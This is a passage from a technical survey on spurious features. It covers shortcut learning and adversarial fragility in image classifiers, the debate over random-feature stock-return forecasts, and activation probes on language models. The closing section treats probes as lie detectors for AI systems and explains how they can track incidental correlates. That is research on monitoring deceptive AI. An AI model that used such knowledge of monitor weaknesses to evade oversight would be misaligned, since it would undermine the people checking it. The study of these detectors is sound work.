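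| Training examples in which the shortcut is right | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 50%, the shortcut contains no information about the label, so the two-layer model's failures only show that the rule is hard to learn. At 90%, the two-layer model learned the shortcut quickly, and the exceptions then dominated training. The one-layer model did not progress beyond the shortcut. Chou and Hoang have not yet tested this explanation by intervening in the training. The two-layer model's success at 90% was also fragile. With a larger penalty on the weights, 21 of the 30 runs still solved every exception, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut.

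The networks in all these results learn to predict the label from the input. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) instead trained a model of what the photographs in each class look like, then assigned each new photograph to the class under which it was most probable. Such a model has to describe the bird as well as the background, so it keeps learning from ordinary examples after it has learned the shortcut. Trained from scratch on Waterbirds, it had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier, and an average accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 88.8%.

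The advantage was smaller on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.4% and average accuracy fell slightly. Li and colleagues also compared simple linear versions of the two approaches on simulated data with about 1,000 noise features. The generative version put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when they made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative version did worse on both ordinary examples and exceptions. Classifying photographs with a generative model is also too slow for most practical uses, because the model has to process each photograph many times for every possible class.

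## Image classifiers that add up many weak features

An image classifier can go wrong by relying on one feature that correlates strongly with the label, such as the background of a bird photograph, or by adding up thousands of features that each predict the label slightly. A classifier that adds up weak features can be very accurate on normal images and still fail when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed in this way so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. In this section, robustness means resistance to such deliberate changes, not to new backgrounds.

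### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains this fragility with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of p weak features equals ηy plus independent noise with variance 1, where η is a small positive number.

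With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all p weak features has the same mean, ηy, but its noise has a standard deviation of 1/√p. Its sign therefore matches the label with probability Φ(η√p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 10,000 this is Φ(3), or 99.9%, so the average is more accurate than the strong feature.

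Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The mean of the average changes from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to Φ(−3), or 0.1%. Each shift is tiny compared with the feature's own noise, but all the shifts push the average the same way. If each feature instead moved up or down by 0.06 independently and with equal probability, the changes would mostly cancel. The average would typically move by only 0.0006, which would barely affect accuracy.

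The more weak features there are, the weaker each one can be without lowering the accuracy of their average. An accuracy of 99.9% requires η = 3/√p, so a shift of 6/√p per feature is enough to reverse nearly every answer.

| Weak features (p) | η | Accuracy of one weak feature | Accuracy of the average | Shift per feature that reverses nearly every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 62% | 99.9% | 0.6 |
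| 10,000 | 0.03 | 51.2% | 99.9% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 50.1% | 99.9% | 0.006 |

Having more features is not harmful in itself. If η stays at 0.03 and p rises from 10,000 to 40,000, accuracy under a shift of 0.02 improves from 84% to 98%. Under a shift of 0.03, averaging the features is no better than guessing in either case. The tolerated shift shrinks only when the extra features let a model reach high accuracy with weaker signals.

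### Why accuracy and robustness conflict

The most accurate classifier for this model adds up each feature's evidence, measured in log-odds. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The weak features together contribute 2η²p on average, which is 18 in the main example, so they almost always determine the answer.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict. If the attacker can shift each feature by 2η, a classifier with 99% accuracy on normal data has at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. When an example labelled +1 has a strong feature of +1, the attack makes its weak features look exactly like those of an example labelled −1. The whole input then looks like a normal example labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets those normal examples right must get the attacked one wrong. More data would not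 help, because the conflict is in the population itself.

A sparse model that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training finds this model. At each step, it searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training example, then trains on the changed version.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the more strongly correlated features also produced robust classifiers, and adding more features made them more accurate but less robust.

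With fewer than about 20,000 training examples, some of 10,000 useless features would also look stronger, by chance, than a typical weak feature in the model.

### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether networks use real but fragile patterns in photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if small changes to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation.

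The researchers started with a normally trained network and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class at random and changed the pixels slightly, typically by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, so that the network would predict that class. They then labelled the photograph with the target class, so a picture that was plainly a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

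In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog might be labeled "frog". The visible features then consistently predicted the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would fail on normal photographs. The table also shows results for Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs of animals in nine groups.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
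|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. In the random version, visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy, because the alterations may slightly affect them too. This effect cannot explain the results of the second version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

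These features still work on new photographs, so they are not accidents of the training sample. A developer who only wants accurate labels for unaltered photographs has good reason to use them. They are spurious only if the task is to classify pictures by what people see in them, since changing these features doesn't change a person's answer.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such features are artefacts or real properties of objects that people fail to notice. It cites an experiment in which people's answers agreed with the machine's labels well above chance for some kinds of adversarial image, so people may sometimes be able to see the patterns.

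Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building training pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had 85.4% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and 21.9% under attack, compared with 95.3% and 0% for one trained in the same way on the original photographs. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on which features are in the training data. But adversarial training reached 70.9% under the same attack, so filtering the data gave only part of the benefit of adversarial training.

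Some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed examples of this kind, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify normal photographs.

### Blaming the number of pixels

Other theories attribute fragility to the number of input dimensions itself. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats each image as a point in a cube with one axis per pixel value. If a region fills less than half of a high-dimensional cube, almost all of its points lie close to its boundary, so a small step can move them outside the region.

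Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally. The theorem then implies that for any classifier, at least 99.9% of the points in a class are either misclassified or within a distance of 1.5 of a misclassified point. By comparison, two random points in a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions are about 23 apart. The distance of 1.5 does not depend on p, so the change per pixel value shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, as in the model with weak features. This change is about 7 brightness levels for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

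The theorem requires each class to be spread widely over the cube, but classes of real photographs are not. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volume of a box containing all the pictures in a class. For 32-by-32-pixel pictures of vegetable seeds, the average box filled less than 10^−1,000 of the cube. The estimate is rough because it relies on many altered copies of a few hundred originals, but the theorem gives no guarantee for classes with a volume anywhere near that small.

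*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* also gives a reason to doubt that dimension alone matters. Replacing each pixel of a digit image with a block of four identical pixels doubles the distance needed to fool every possible classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. Classifiers are far more fragile on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are more complex, than on enlarged digits with a similar number of dimensions.

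Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking the same images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and training separate networks at each size. They then measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This average fell about sixfold from the smallest size to the largest for photographs of food, and more than twentyfold for AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator.

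Part of this fall comes from averaging over more pixels. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so an attack with the same total length would have an average squared change 39 times smaller. The observed falls were smaller than that, so the total length needed rose by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the AI-generated pictures. The extra pixels behaved partly like copies and partly like new weak features. The researchers suggest that the effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures because identifying a generator relies on weaker cues.

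### Architecture and training

Networks with the same number of inputs can differ greatly in robustness. Training outweighed resolution on the food photographs, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a common image network) at 400 pixels a side tolerated an average squared change about four times as large as a normally trained one did at 64. But on the AI-generated pictures, the adversarially trained network at the largest size tolerated only about a thirtieth as much as the normally trained one at the smallest.

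Training data also affect accuracy under attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained the same network on different mixtures of real and synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy under attack was 57% with only real pictures and 74% when 90% were synthetic, although the number of pixels was the same.

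*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images. It proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common networks grows like √p, where p is the number of inputs. The dependence on p persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished with stronger regularisation, which limits how sharply a network's output reacts to small changes in its input. A large number of inputs therefore seems to make vulnerability more likely but not inevitable.

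### Interference inside the network

A more recent explanation is that networks may have too few dimensions for their features. A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

An attacker can add up these small overlaps. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the network's reading of the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, even though the target is absent. The arithmetic is similar to that of the weak features, but these small effects come from how the network stores information and need not reflect correlations in the data.

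Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to pass information about many classes through fewer dimensions. Successful attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

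The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the output and used the overlaps in that layer to predict how attacks would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects for a two-dimensional layer, but that network classified only 59% of normal pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger L2 penalty on the weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

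In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition generally made toy models more fragile, and that adversarial training reduced superposition in them. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they measured superposition indirectly. They suggest that new networks learned something useful from Ilyas and colleagues' altered photographs because the alterations contained overlapping combinations of useful features. If so, the two explanations are compatible.

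### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset, tested with a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on normal images | Best ordinary model on normal images |
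|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels of 255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels of 255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap on normal images arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures. Robust models were still 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the test, than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Wu and colleagues' best model was nearly as accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, at 75.0%, and more accurate on normal images, at 95.8%.

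A perfect score on this test may be impossible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% as models and datasets grew. People also scored about 90% in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer looked like their original class. Reaching 90% with 2024 methods would take a model about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

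Some attacks on robust networks also fool people, which suggests that these networks and people use some of the same features. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, cautions against concluding that robust networks sort images as people do.

The cause of the fragility is still in dispute. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether their resolution effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause fragility, and that its importance probably varies between models. A direct test would change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network while holding everything else fixed, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this.

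## Stock returns predicted from thousands of random features

Extra features made image classifiers more accurate but easier to attack, whereas they seemed only to improve forecasts of stock returns. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict market returns better than simple models do. Their argument is the strongest challenge to the claim that more features are worse, because returns are very noisy and some training sets had only 12 examples.

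### 12,000 features from 15 predictors

The forecasts start from 15 monthly predictors of the US stock market, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's return. The researchers expanded these into random Fourier features. To make each pair of features, they drew a random weight for each predictor from a normal distribution, added up the weighted predictors, doubled the total, and took the sine and cosine of the result. For example, two predictors of 0.5 and −1 with weights of 0.3 and 0.8 give a total of −0.65, which doubles to −1.3, so the features are sin(−1.3) = −0.96 and cos(−1.3) = 0.27. Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features.

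A weighted sum of these features can approximate curved relationships that a weighted sum of the 15 predictors cannot. But all 12,000 features are computed from the same 15 numbers, so they add no information, and the intrinsic dimension of the data is still at most 15. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when an analyst adds thousands of irrelevant measurements. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Virtue of Complexity*, warning that their findings are "not license to add arbitrary predictors".

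Each month, the researchers fitted a linear model to the previous 12 months of data and forecast the next month's return. A simulated investor then held an amount of the market index proportional to the forecast. The researchers measured the investor's performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

In data from 1926 to 2020, the investor's returns varied widely when the number of features was close to the number of months. With more features, the returns varied less and the Sharpe ratio rose, reaching about 0.4 a year with the largest models. The part of the return not explained by holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9 (values above about 2 count as significant). *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, reports the same pattern for bonds, commodities, currencies and foreign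 shares. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) also found that the investor sold almost everything before 14 of 15 recessions, which they interpreted as behavior the model had learned.

### Why the error can fall again

In double descent, test error falls as an analyst adds features, rises to a peak when p is about equal to n, and then falls again. In benign overfitting, a related phenomenon, a model fits its training data exactly, including the noise, and still predicts new data well.

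The second fall comes from minimum-norm interpolation, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The same solution raised worst-group error in the bird photographs. Ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero.

A single training example shows why extra features can help. Suppose its label is 1 and all its features equal 1. With one feature, the weight must be 1 to fit the label. With 100 features, the minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of 0.01. If the label was pure noise, both models have fitted that noise perfectly. On a new example whose features are independently +1 or −1, the first model's prediction is off by 1, while the second's is typically off by 0.1 because the contributions from its small weights mostly cancel.

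The larger model also shrinks the signal. It gives the first feature a weight of only 0.01, but the weight should be 1 if that feature determines the label.

For many examples and uncorrelated features of equal variance, both effects have exact formulas. Let γ = p/n, let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and let r² be the size of the signal, meaning the variance of the part of the label that the features determine. The expected squared error in predicting that part is

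σ²γ / (1 − γ) when γ is below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) when γ is above 1

*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) gives a more general version, which builds on work by Trevor Hastie and colleagues. The first term of the second formula is the lost signal. The n training examples cover only n of the p directions in which the true weights could point, so the model recovers on average a share n/p of the signal. The second term is the harm from fitting noise.

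The table sets r² to 1 and compares a strong signal (σ² = 0.1) with a weak one (σ² = 19, so the features account for 5% of the variance in the labels).

| γ = p/n | Harm from noise | Signal lost | Total error, strong signal | Total error, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 × σ² | 0 | 0.10 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 9 × σ² | 0 | 0.90 | 171 |
| 2 | 1 × σ² | 50% | 0.60 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 × σ² | 90% | 0.91 | 3.0 |
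| 1,000 | 0.001 × σ² | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.02 |

With the weak signal, raising γ from 0.9 to 1,000 cuts the error from 171 to 1.02, which is still worse than the error of exactly 1 from forecasting zero for every example. In this setting, minimum-norm interpolation can beat the zero forecast only if r² is more than γ/(γ − 1) times σ², so the signal must be larger than the noise. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) reports that forecasts of stock returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variance. At 5%, r² is about a twentieth of σ².

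Double descent occurs even when the features contain no signal. With r² = 0, only the noise term remains, and it still falls after the peak, so a second descent is not evidence that a model has learned any signal.

The theory behind the "virtue of complexity" adds two things to this formula. One is that a small model may leave out part of the signal. Suppose the signal is spread evenly over 120 features and the analyst has 12 months of data. A model with 24 features has access to 20% of the signal and recovers half of that, or 10% of the total. A model with all 120 features has access to the whole signal and recovers a tenth of it, which is also 10%. The investor's expected profit is the same with either model, but the harm from noise is at least nine times smaller with the larger one, so its Sharpe ratio is higher.

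An investor can also profit from forecasts with a large squared error. If the true expected return alternates between +1% and −1%, forecasts of +5% and −5% have a larger squared error than a forecast of zero, but they always have the right sign. Squared error and profit can therefore rank models differently, and the theory is about profit.

### From similar months to momentum

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) accepts most of this theory but disputes that it explains the results from 12 months of data. Nagel argues that the method trades as if recent gains or losses will continue, a pattern called momentum, whether or not the data contain that pattern.

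When a linear model has more features than training examples, its minimum-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the training labels. The labels here are the 12 most recent returns, and their weights are

w = K⁻¹k

where k lists how similar the current month's features are to those of each training month, and K lists how similar the training months are to one another. Multiplying by the inverse of K stops months that resemble each other from counting twice. The returns do not appear in this formula, so the weights depend only on the predictors.

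With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is close to e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between the months' sets of 15 predictors. Adding features makes this approximation more accurate, so the largest models are all close to one fixed rule.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the months most similar to the present are usually the most recent ones. Suppose the squared distance between two months grows by v for every month that separates them. The table shows similarity to the present when the predictors are calm (v = 0.1) and when they are more volatile (v = 0.2).

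| Months ago | Similarity, calm predictors | Similarity, volatile predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In this idealised example, multiplying by K⁻¹ gives the earlier months zero weight, because they are similar to the present only through the latest month. The forecast is 0.82 times the latest return in calm periods and 0.67 times in volatile ones. The investor therefore follows momentum, buying after a gain, and takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile.

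The real forecasts spread the weight over more months, partly because the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation within the 12-month window, which in effect adds some weight to every month. Nagel computed the actual weights and found that, on average, they were highest for the latest month and declined for earlier ones.

The same formula could learn from a longer training period. With decades of data, it would give high weights to much earlier months when dividends, inflation and interest rates were similar to their current levels, and the forecast would reflect the returns that followed. A 12-month training period is too short to include such months.

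### Replacing the model with a fixed rule

Nagel tested this account with a rule that needs no training. It averages the last 12 monthly returns, with weights that decline evenly from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, then divides by the average variance of the 15 predictors over those months. The table compares this rule with the 12,000-feature model. The information ratio is like the Sharpe ratio, but is based only on the return that holding the market does not explain.

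| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, 12-month training | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Real data, 60-month training | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Real data, 120-month training | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Artificial returns that tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Artificial predictors | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The fixed rule did better than the model on the real data. Once Nagel accounted for the rule's returns, about two-thirds of the model's unexplained return disappeared, and the rest was not significant. A version that computed similarities directly from the 15 predictors, without any random features, accounted for almost all of the unexplained return. The fixed rule also tended to reduce its position before recessions, simply because the predictors became more volatile.

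For the fourth row, Nagel added random noise to the real returns so that gains tended to precede losses. A method that had learned momentum from the data should have stopped using it, but the model kept buying after gains and lost money. The loss was not quite significant at the 5% level, but its direction is informative because a method that relied on the training data alone should have made roughly nothing. The reversals amount to correlations of roughly −0.1 to −0.15 between nearby months, while chance correlations across 12 months have a standard deviation of 0.29, so no method could reliably detect the reversals in 12 months.

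The last row uses the real returns with artificial predictors. Nagel estimated how each predictor depends on its previous value, then randomly flipped the sign of each month's unexpected change. This preserves how slowly the predictors move and when they are volatile, but removes most of any information their values held about future returns. Performance hardly fell. The test does not rule out that the timing of volatile periods, which the flips preserve, helps predict returns.

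### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, and argue that complex models can learn from small samples, though there are limits to what they can learn.

In another test, as Nagel describes it, they replaced the real predictors with random series that changed just as slowly, and the strategy no longer worked. This does not establish that the strategy needs the information in the real predictors, because the artificial series had constant volatility, so the test also removed the variation in volatility that the momentum rule depends on. Nagel's sign flips are better evidence on this point because they kept that variation, and the strategy still worked.

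Another dispute concerns the random weights. The original study measured performance separately for 1,000 random draws of the weights and averaged the results. Daniel Buncic instead averaged the forecasts across draws before measuring performance, and larger models no longer had an advantage. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. This is a reasonable defence of complexity in general, but it does not affect Nagel's analysis, because with 12,000 features it hardly matters which weights are drawn.

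Nagel also calculated how well any such model could do if the theory were true. With 12 months of data, 12,000 uncorrelated features and the noise level from the original paper's examples, the annual Sharpe ratio would be 0.017. Even if the features determined returns perfectly, it would be about 0.10, because a model can learn about only 12 of the 12,000 directions from 12 months of data. Both figures are far below the reported 0.4.

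These limits are less decisive than they look because random Fourier features built from 15 predictors are strongly correlated. A few directions may account for much of their variation, so a model could learn more from 12 months of data than the calculation allows. Kelly and Malamud make a related distinction between nominal and effective complexity. The tests with altered data are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the calculation's assumption about how the features vary.

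### Comparisons with an average and with zero

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured forecast error directly, using training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. It found clear double descent in all three, but ridge regression with a very large penalty had a lower error at every ratio of features to months. With such a penalty, the forecast is practically the average return in the training window.

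The result shows why the number of features can be a misleading measure of a model's complexity. Guo and colleagues instead measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the training labels. By this measure, a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion has about one free parameter, its intercept, while an unpenalised model with 15 features and an intercept has 16. They also prove that if the true weights are all zero, the best penalty is infinite.

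The original model had no intercept. Guo and colleagues attribute its success to features with nonzero averages, which can partly substitute for one. The model's forecasts correlated with the historical average return, and its forecasting power disappeared when they centred the features so that each averaged zero. Models trained on the real predictors also did not significantly outperform models trained on randomly resampled predictors.

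This explanation overlaps with Nagel's. The average of the last 12 returns is a simple momentum signal, since it is high after a good year and low after a bad one. The two accounts differ over how much the weights favour recent months and respond to volatility, but the forecast comes from averaging recent returns in both.

The strategy's success also depends heavily on the period. Nagel found that nearly all its gains beyond the market's came before the 1970s. Coqueret and Laguerre, who did not adjust for the market's gains, found average returns of 4% a month over the full sample, but 7% in 2005–2019 and only 0.5% in 1975–1989. When they increased the number that multiplies the weighted predictors before the sine and cosine are taken, the returns became steadier but their average fell towards zero. This follows from the similarity formula, because a larger multiplier makes all months look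 dissimilar and shrinks every position.

Coqueret and Laguerre are mainly concerned that the relation between predictors and returns changes over time. Laguerre examines this problem for random features with a ridge penalty, using a forecast of zero as the benchmark. Below a certain penalty, the model cannot beat the benchmark however strong the signal is. Above that penalty, the model can beat it if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and a larger penalty lowers the signal strength needed. If the relation between predictors and returns changes between training and use, the model needs a stronger signal.

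Such models can still be useful. Laguerre used the theory to choose a minimum penalty for real market forecasts, and the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. But this gain depends on a deliberate penalty, and the most striking results from 12 months of data came from models with almost no penalty.

### Dense and sparse solutions

Minimum-norm interpolation gives some weight to every feature. Basis pursuit, a sparse alternative, also fits the training data exactly but minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the quantity the lasso penalises. It always has a solution with no more nonzero weights than there are training examples.

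Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, compared the two on a different task, choosing a portfolio from many individual stocks. They used 180 months of training data and expanded the stocks' characteristics into as many as 432 million candidate factors, each the return on a portfolio weighted by one random feature. The sparse solution used at most 180 of these factors.

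With fewer candidates, the dense solution did better than the sparse one, but its performance then levelled off while the sparse one kept improving. With all 432 million candidates, the sparse solution was slightly ahead, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. The difference is small, but it is surprising if one expects a larger search to produce more chance matches. One possible reason, favoured by Afsharhajari and Li, is that a larger set of candidates includes closer approximations to the few combinations that matter.

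Sparse models would not necessarily suit market timing. L1 methods need few examples when only a few features matter, but Laguerre cites a proof that the lasso is inadequate when signals are weak. With weak signals, ridge can still beat a zero forecast if its penalty is large enough. Stock selection also offers more data than market timing, because each month provides returns for many stocks instead of one index.

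### Learned or built in

Every forecast in the original study used only earlier data, so its success was not due to leakage. But predicting well on new data does not show that the strategy learned from past data, because a rule fixed in advance can also predict well. As with the cancer data, shuffling the labels would not distinguish these two explanations, because the strategy would fail in both cases.

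Nagel's reversal test is more informative because it replaces one pattern with its opposite. A method that learns should change its behaviour, or at least stop using the old pattern, and this one did neither. Comparing the model with the fixed rule is a second check, since a model that cannot beat a rule with no training gives little evidence of having learned from its training data.

More data can also help to tell the two apart. In market timing, the model did worse with 60 or 120 months of data than with 12. This is odd for a method that learns from examples, although a changing economy could make old data less useful. In the stock-selection study that Afsharhajari and Li built on, 360 months gave much better results than 12. Nagel takes this as a sign that the large models there had found real patterns.

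The market-timing model had 1,000 times as many features as training examples, yet chance correlations did little damage because the minimum-norm solution spread the fitted noise so thinly. Its predictions mostly reflected the method's built-in tendency to give recent months more weight, which happened to suit the twentieth-century stock market. The results therefore contradict the simplest argument against extra features, but they do not show that thousands of features can extract a signal from 12 months of returns.

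## Probes and sparse autoencoders on language models

The stock-return forecasts used up to 12,000 features and as few as 12 examples, and researchers who study language models also often have far more features than examples. At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment it reads. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its features and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Developers want to use probes to detect lying and other dangerous behaviour in AI systems, so it matters what a probe has learned to detect.

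### Training a probe

To build a lie detector, a researcher runs labelled texts through the language model and records the activations at one layer, either at the last word or averaged over the text. The language model's own weights do not change. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, usually with an L2 penalty:

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant.

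Models with up to 8 billion weights commonly have between 768 and 4,096 activations per layer. Labelled texts are scarcer. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that developers can train a probe on tens to hundreds of examples. With 4,096 activations and 300 texts, Cover's result implies that a linear probe can fit any labelling, so its training accuracy is not evidence that it has found a real pattern.

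Accuracy on held-out texts rules out a fit due to chance alone, but it does not show how the probe succeeds. The activations may represent the concept directly, or they may only identify the words in the text, and the probe itself has learned the task from those words. The probe may also rely on another property of the texts that happens to correlate with the label.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a meaningless one to find out how much the probe can learn by itself. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task was to predict a label that had been randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary and stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

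A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising the label of each word. Memorising also works on held-out sentences, because each word keeps its label there. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, all probes would do equally badly on held-out sentences and the comparison would be of little use. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

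| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the large network predicts nonsense labels almost as well, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

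Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they are unlike language because their ideal solution is pure memorisation. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise.

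Newer control tasks target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC in the two models tested (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking).

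A probe can have high selectivity even if the activations don't encode the target property, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that they do. If all the lies in a dataset are also rude, a probe that detects rudeness will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Comparing against random labels cannot detect an incidental correlation, just as shuffling the labels in the cancer data could not.

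### Labels that always agree

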